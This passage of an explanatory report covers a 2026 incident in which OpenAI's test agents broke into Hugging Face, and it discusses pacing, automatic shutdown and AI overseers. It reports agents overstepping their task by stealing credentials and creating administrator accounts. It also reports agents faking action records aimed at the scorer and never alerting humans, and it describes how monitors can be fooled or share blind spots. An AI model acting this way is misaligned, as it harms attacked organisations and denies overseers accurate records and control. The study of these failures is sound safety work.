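Confirming the stop took much longer. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down everything that used the same family of models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

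Hugging Face locked the agents out within about two days of their first commands, while OpenAI took almost eight days to notice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI helped detect the attack and then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so it ran an open-weight model on its own servers instead. Since the attack, serious alerts at Hugging Face reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

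Luck may have helped too. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The agents' deadlines were much shorter than any of these delays. One agent was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Anyone who wanted to step in between the two messages would have had a few minutes at most. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs.

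### Why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but it didn't use them in these tests. It also left out the safeguards on the models it offers customers, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how good a model is at it. This is a sensible reason to remove filters, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads and raises alerts.

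OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If staff had then responded as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the agents at least 18 hours before it. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if people act on it, which they did not do on 27 June. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to such tests, paused some training, and adopted its 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts.

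### The outside investigation and its limits

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials, and another that it had no way to report anything.

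In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent also faked part of the record of what it did. The fakes investigators found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. If agents can alter the record of their actions, a monitor that relies on it may miss what they did.

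The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the first messages in May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company's safeguards and response. The figures for delays in the table therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account, though the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

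The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Members of Congress responded with bills and letters to OpenAI. The leaders of a cybersecurity subcommittee wrote in a bipartisan letter that OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for the logs in August. OpenAI referred him to the published reports instead, and Casar (2026) replied that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also asked about reports, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied, that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

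The incident may have been larger than OpenAI's account suggests. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, cited researchers who found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. According to Blumenthal (2026), the researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the posts by June. If they are right, the company had another early warning that does not appear in its timeline.

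### Slow people or missing safeguards?

Missing safeguards appear to account for most of the 54 days, since people can pass on a warning within a month without thinking at machine speed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main security lessons, such as isolating whatever runs code, are older than the incident, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new.

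OpenAI's experiments also support this reading. Running agents with the standard instructions and software of its customer products could reduce their tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A proportional drop in attackers would have left about seven instead of 700. Even seven might have been enough, since a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers.

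Slow human responses matter more once an attack is under way. Suppose OpenAI had missed every earlier sign, but an alert had gone off when the agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face. If staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the agents at 21:41. By then the agents had already stolen several credentials, including a key to Hugging Face's internal network, but they did not get administrator access to a whole group of servers until around midnight. Staff would have prevented the worst of the attack with a little over two hours to spare. If the agents had worked twice as fast, they would have had that access by about 20:00, before staff could stop them.

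Better safeguards may also become less effective as agents improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. These agents made little effort to hide from people, so a more secretive group could have gone unnoticed for longer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

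AISI had a smaller incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* says the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

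The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. AISI acted much faster than OpenAI once it had noticed, but the agents had already been active for up to three days.

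## Ways to keep oversight as fast as the systems

People can keep up with faster AI systems if they respond sooner or have more time to respond. Automatic stops, decisions made in advance and AI overseers shorten response times. Pacing, which means limiting how fast capability grows so that safeguards keep up, gives people more time before the next model arrives.

### From the 30-minute rule to automatic shutdown

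After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send that alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system picks up worrying activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection even if OpenAI meets both time limits. A pause at that point would stop an agent that needs 90 minutes to overwrite a company's backups, but one that needs 45 minutes would already have finished.

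The rule's main weakness is that it depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

| Arrangement | If staff are unsure | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decide case by case | The activity may continue | The activity continues |
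| 30-minute rule | Staff pause the activity | The activity continues |
| Automatic end to unanswered tests (in development) | Staff pause the activity | The test ends after a short wait |
| Fully automatic shutdown (eventual aim) | The activity has already stopped | The activity has already stopped |

Stock exchanges have used automatic stops, known as circuit breakers, for decades. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. OpenAI similarly plans stronger measures for more severe misbehaviour.

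The comparison with trading halts has limits. An exchange can watch a price, while an AI company has to rely on a monitor's judgment of what an agent is doing. Markets also reopen automatically, because the halt is meant to give traders time to think. An agent pursuing the wrong goal would probably carry on where it left off, so a person should find out what triggered the halt before letting the agent restart.

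Badly chosen triggers can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended the breaker. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt.

False stops are also likely to affect a larger share of tasks as agents take on longer ones. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops an agent once in every 1,000 hours of work. A one-hour task has a 0.1% chance of a false stop, but a task that runs for 30 days has a 51% chance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the company's monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and defensive cybersecurity. Companies will be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive. They would have less reason to do so if a pause saved the agent's work and a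 person could resume it within minutes.

An automatic monitor that stops an agent makes a judgment that would otherwise fall to a person. This can still be human oversight if people choose the triggers, learn of every stop, check some of the cases the monitor let through, and decide when work restarts. If nobody does these things, one automatic system is controlling another. Letting a monitor stop work is usually much safer than letting it approve work, because people can resume most tasks after a mistaken stop. Services that people depend on are the exception, and they need a fallback.

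Automatic stopping works well against agents that merely act faster. It is less reliable after a sudden jump in capability, when a new model may do harm in ways its monitor has never encountered. It is then safer to use simple triggers, such as stopping any agent that contacts a computer outside an approved list, because these don't depend on working out what the agent is planning.

### Thresholds and plans set in advance

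A company can save time in an emergency by agreeing beforehand what would make it act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

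On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached this level and required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It confirmed the finding on 1 September. Acting on preliminary evidence was sensible because a company may use a model internally for weeks before it is certain what level the model has reached.

How early a company has to act depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a threshold is at 100 on some capability scale, and its safeguards take three months to build. In the first row, software quality doubles every 4.5 months, which is the pace at the start of Chan and colleagues' explosion example.

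| How capability grows | Level at which work on safeguards must start |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 63 |
| Twice as fast | 40 |
| Ten times as fast | 1 |
| Next model may be eight times as capable | 12.5 |

At ten times the pace, the company would have to start when its models were at 1% of the threshold, so the threshold would hardly help it decide when to act. The last row shows sudden growth, where a model at 13 may look harmless but its successor could be over the threshold on the day it finishes training. To prepare for this, companies need to have the safeguards ready before they train the next model, whatever the current one can do.

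Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the Critical threshold, and had dissolved the team responsible for it in July. Such revisions may improve a policy, but outsiders can't rely much on a threshold that a company can change under pressure.

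An emergency plan has to say who may do what. OpenAI's new rules will cover who can stop or restart a run, who isolates systems and who notifies the people affected. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type of task or agent, so that staff don't have to find each one. Besides emergency plans, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and work with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. Rehearsals are especially useful when capabilities grow fast, because they show which steps take too long while there is still time to shorten them. They help less with surprises nobody thought to rehearse.

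### Reporting on automated research

Governments can't activate a plan in time if they don't know that research is speeding up. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest that companies report AI's share of the research, how they oversee it, and what goes wrong. Governments could also place outside supervisors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors at power plants.

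Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have.

An outside assessment in autumn 2026 shows the value and limits of such access. The testing organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds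 that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Governments could avoid this problem by receiving the full evidence in confidence.

Reports also have to come more often as progress speeds up, because more happens between one report and the next.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's response to the July incident is the clearest example so far of a company slowing its own research. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, staff strengthened the isolation of research systems, tested it with simulated attacks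 and extended monitoring. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and was still delaying some smaller ones on 1 September.

The pause shows that a leading company can stop important work and use the time to fix known problems, but two weeks may not be enough for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as reliably detecting a model that hides its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work or releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. All the frontier companies had already signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

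### What a speed limit would measure

A shared limit needs a measure that every company can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a text has *N* tokens, and the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its loss and perplexity are then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

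perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to go below certain perplexity levels until they had improved their understanding and monitoring of AI behaviour by a specified amount.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A limit based on loss might therefore give some warning of a jump in capability before a company finishes the model.

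But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would have allowed that entire gain. Lorica adds that, according to Anthropic, such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, so progress might jump when the limit was lifted.

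In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but prefer other forms of pacing. One objection is that companies could game the measure. For instance, a company could probably build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. A company could also make its figures hard to compare with others' by testing on different text.

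Chan and colleagues suggest a limit on capability gains per period, which would address the problem more directly, but capability has no agreed unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular measures. Progress looks like a steady straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score, but curves sharply upwards when measured by the length of task that models can complete. If task length were a true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. A new model could therefore exceed the limit on one scale and easily meet it on the other. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

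A cap would probably need several measures of capability, including one taken after all training is complete. It would also have to cover internal use. If a sudden jump in capability put a model far above the cap, the company could store it securely and not use it until overseers caught up.

### Diverting researchers from capability work

A company could also slow an intelligence explosion by moving AI researchers from capability work to something else. Li and colleagues derive what share of them it would have to move to turn explosive growth into steady exponential growth.

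Let software quality *A* start at 1, and let the share of researchers who stay on capability work be A^(−γ). A higher γ (gamma) means that the company moves people away faster. Putting this share into the feedback equation gives

growth rate ∝ A^(λ − β − γλ).

The growth rate stays constant if the exponent is zero, which requires γ = 1 − β/λ, or 1 − 1/*r*. γ is about 0.28 with Chan and colleagues' values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

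| Software quality | Share diverted | Capability workforce compared with the start | Months to get there | Months without diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 47% | 5 times | 15 | 11 |
| 100 times | 72% | 28 times | 30 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 85% | 146 times | 45 | 18 |

Even with 85% of the automated workforce diverted, capability research would have far more labour than at the start, because the workforce would by then be a thousand times as large. The policy would add about 27 months to the time software takes to become a thousand times as good, which could be enough for a new law or a new kind of safeguard.

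These figures illustrate a simple model and are not a forecast. If *r* were higher, the company would have to divert more. It would also have to know how good its software was and adjust the share as the software improved. If the software suddenly became ten times better, the company would have to raise the share from nothing to 47% at once, and could do so only after the jump. Diversion therefore helps more with fast growth than with sudden growth, and oversight may fall behind even when growth is fast but not sudden.

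### AI overseers

AI overseers are the only remedy here that could grow as fast as the systems. At OpenAI, small classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI models, which examine the monitored model's actions and reasoning, and the sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. That amount is substantial but manageable, and a company that runs ten times as many agents can run ten times as many monitors. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

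The overseers may share the flaws of the systems they watch. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, three monitors together miss only 0.1%. But if all three miss the same 3% of harmful actions because they learned from similar data, together they miss just over 3%, about 30 times as many. Adding more monitors of the same kind would barely help.

Shared flaws could also make an overseer easy to persuade. In the July incident, agents often accepted goals from other agents without checking who had set them. A monitor built from a similar model might accept an agent's explanation just as readily. A monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning also inherits any errors in it. Pachocki said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused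 AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Companies can reduce the problem by using monitors from different developers, adding controls that involve no AI, and having people check random samples. They can also monitor a new model with an older one that they have tested for longer. This works best when capabilities grow smoothly, since after a large jump the older model may be too weak to understand the new one. Scalable oversight methods might let a weaker model oversee a much stronger one, but they are still unproven for a gap that large. AI overseers are probably essential to handle the volume of work, though they should not be the only safeguard against a new model.

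### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks and still released one of the leading models in September, which suggests that the objection is weak against short pauses, though it is much stronger against long ones. A common limit would help, since no company would fall behind by keeping to it, but someone would have to make sure that they all did.

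This is harder between states. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they cannot easily detect a better algorithm. A treaty that only limited computing power could therefore miss an intelligence explosion driven by better software. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools now, and building trust by sharing incidents and early warning signs. An agreement would have to be working before an explosion began, because catching a cheater takes time. If it takes inspectors three months, and the cheater's software becomes twice as good every 4.5 months, the software improves 1.6-fold before they catch it. At ten times that pace, it improves about a hundredfold.

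Slowing AI down also delays its benefits, such as new medicines, and some people will die who could have lived. That is a reason not to pause without a clear plan for using the time. But the company could assign some of the diverted researchers to work on these benefits. In the example above, by the time software was a thousand times as good, 85% of a vast automated workforce would be free to work on disease as well as oversight. Medical progress might then slow only a little, although the researchers would be using weaker models than they could have had.

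A government could abuse the power to set the pace of AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let it slow every company except a favoured one. Public limits that apply equally to all companies, independent measurement and a right of appeal would make this harder. They would not remove the risk, because officials would still decide which measure to use and when a company had met the conditions for going further. Even an equal limit may favour today's leaders if it stops smaller rivals from catching up, so it should bind only the companies at the frontier.
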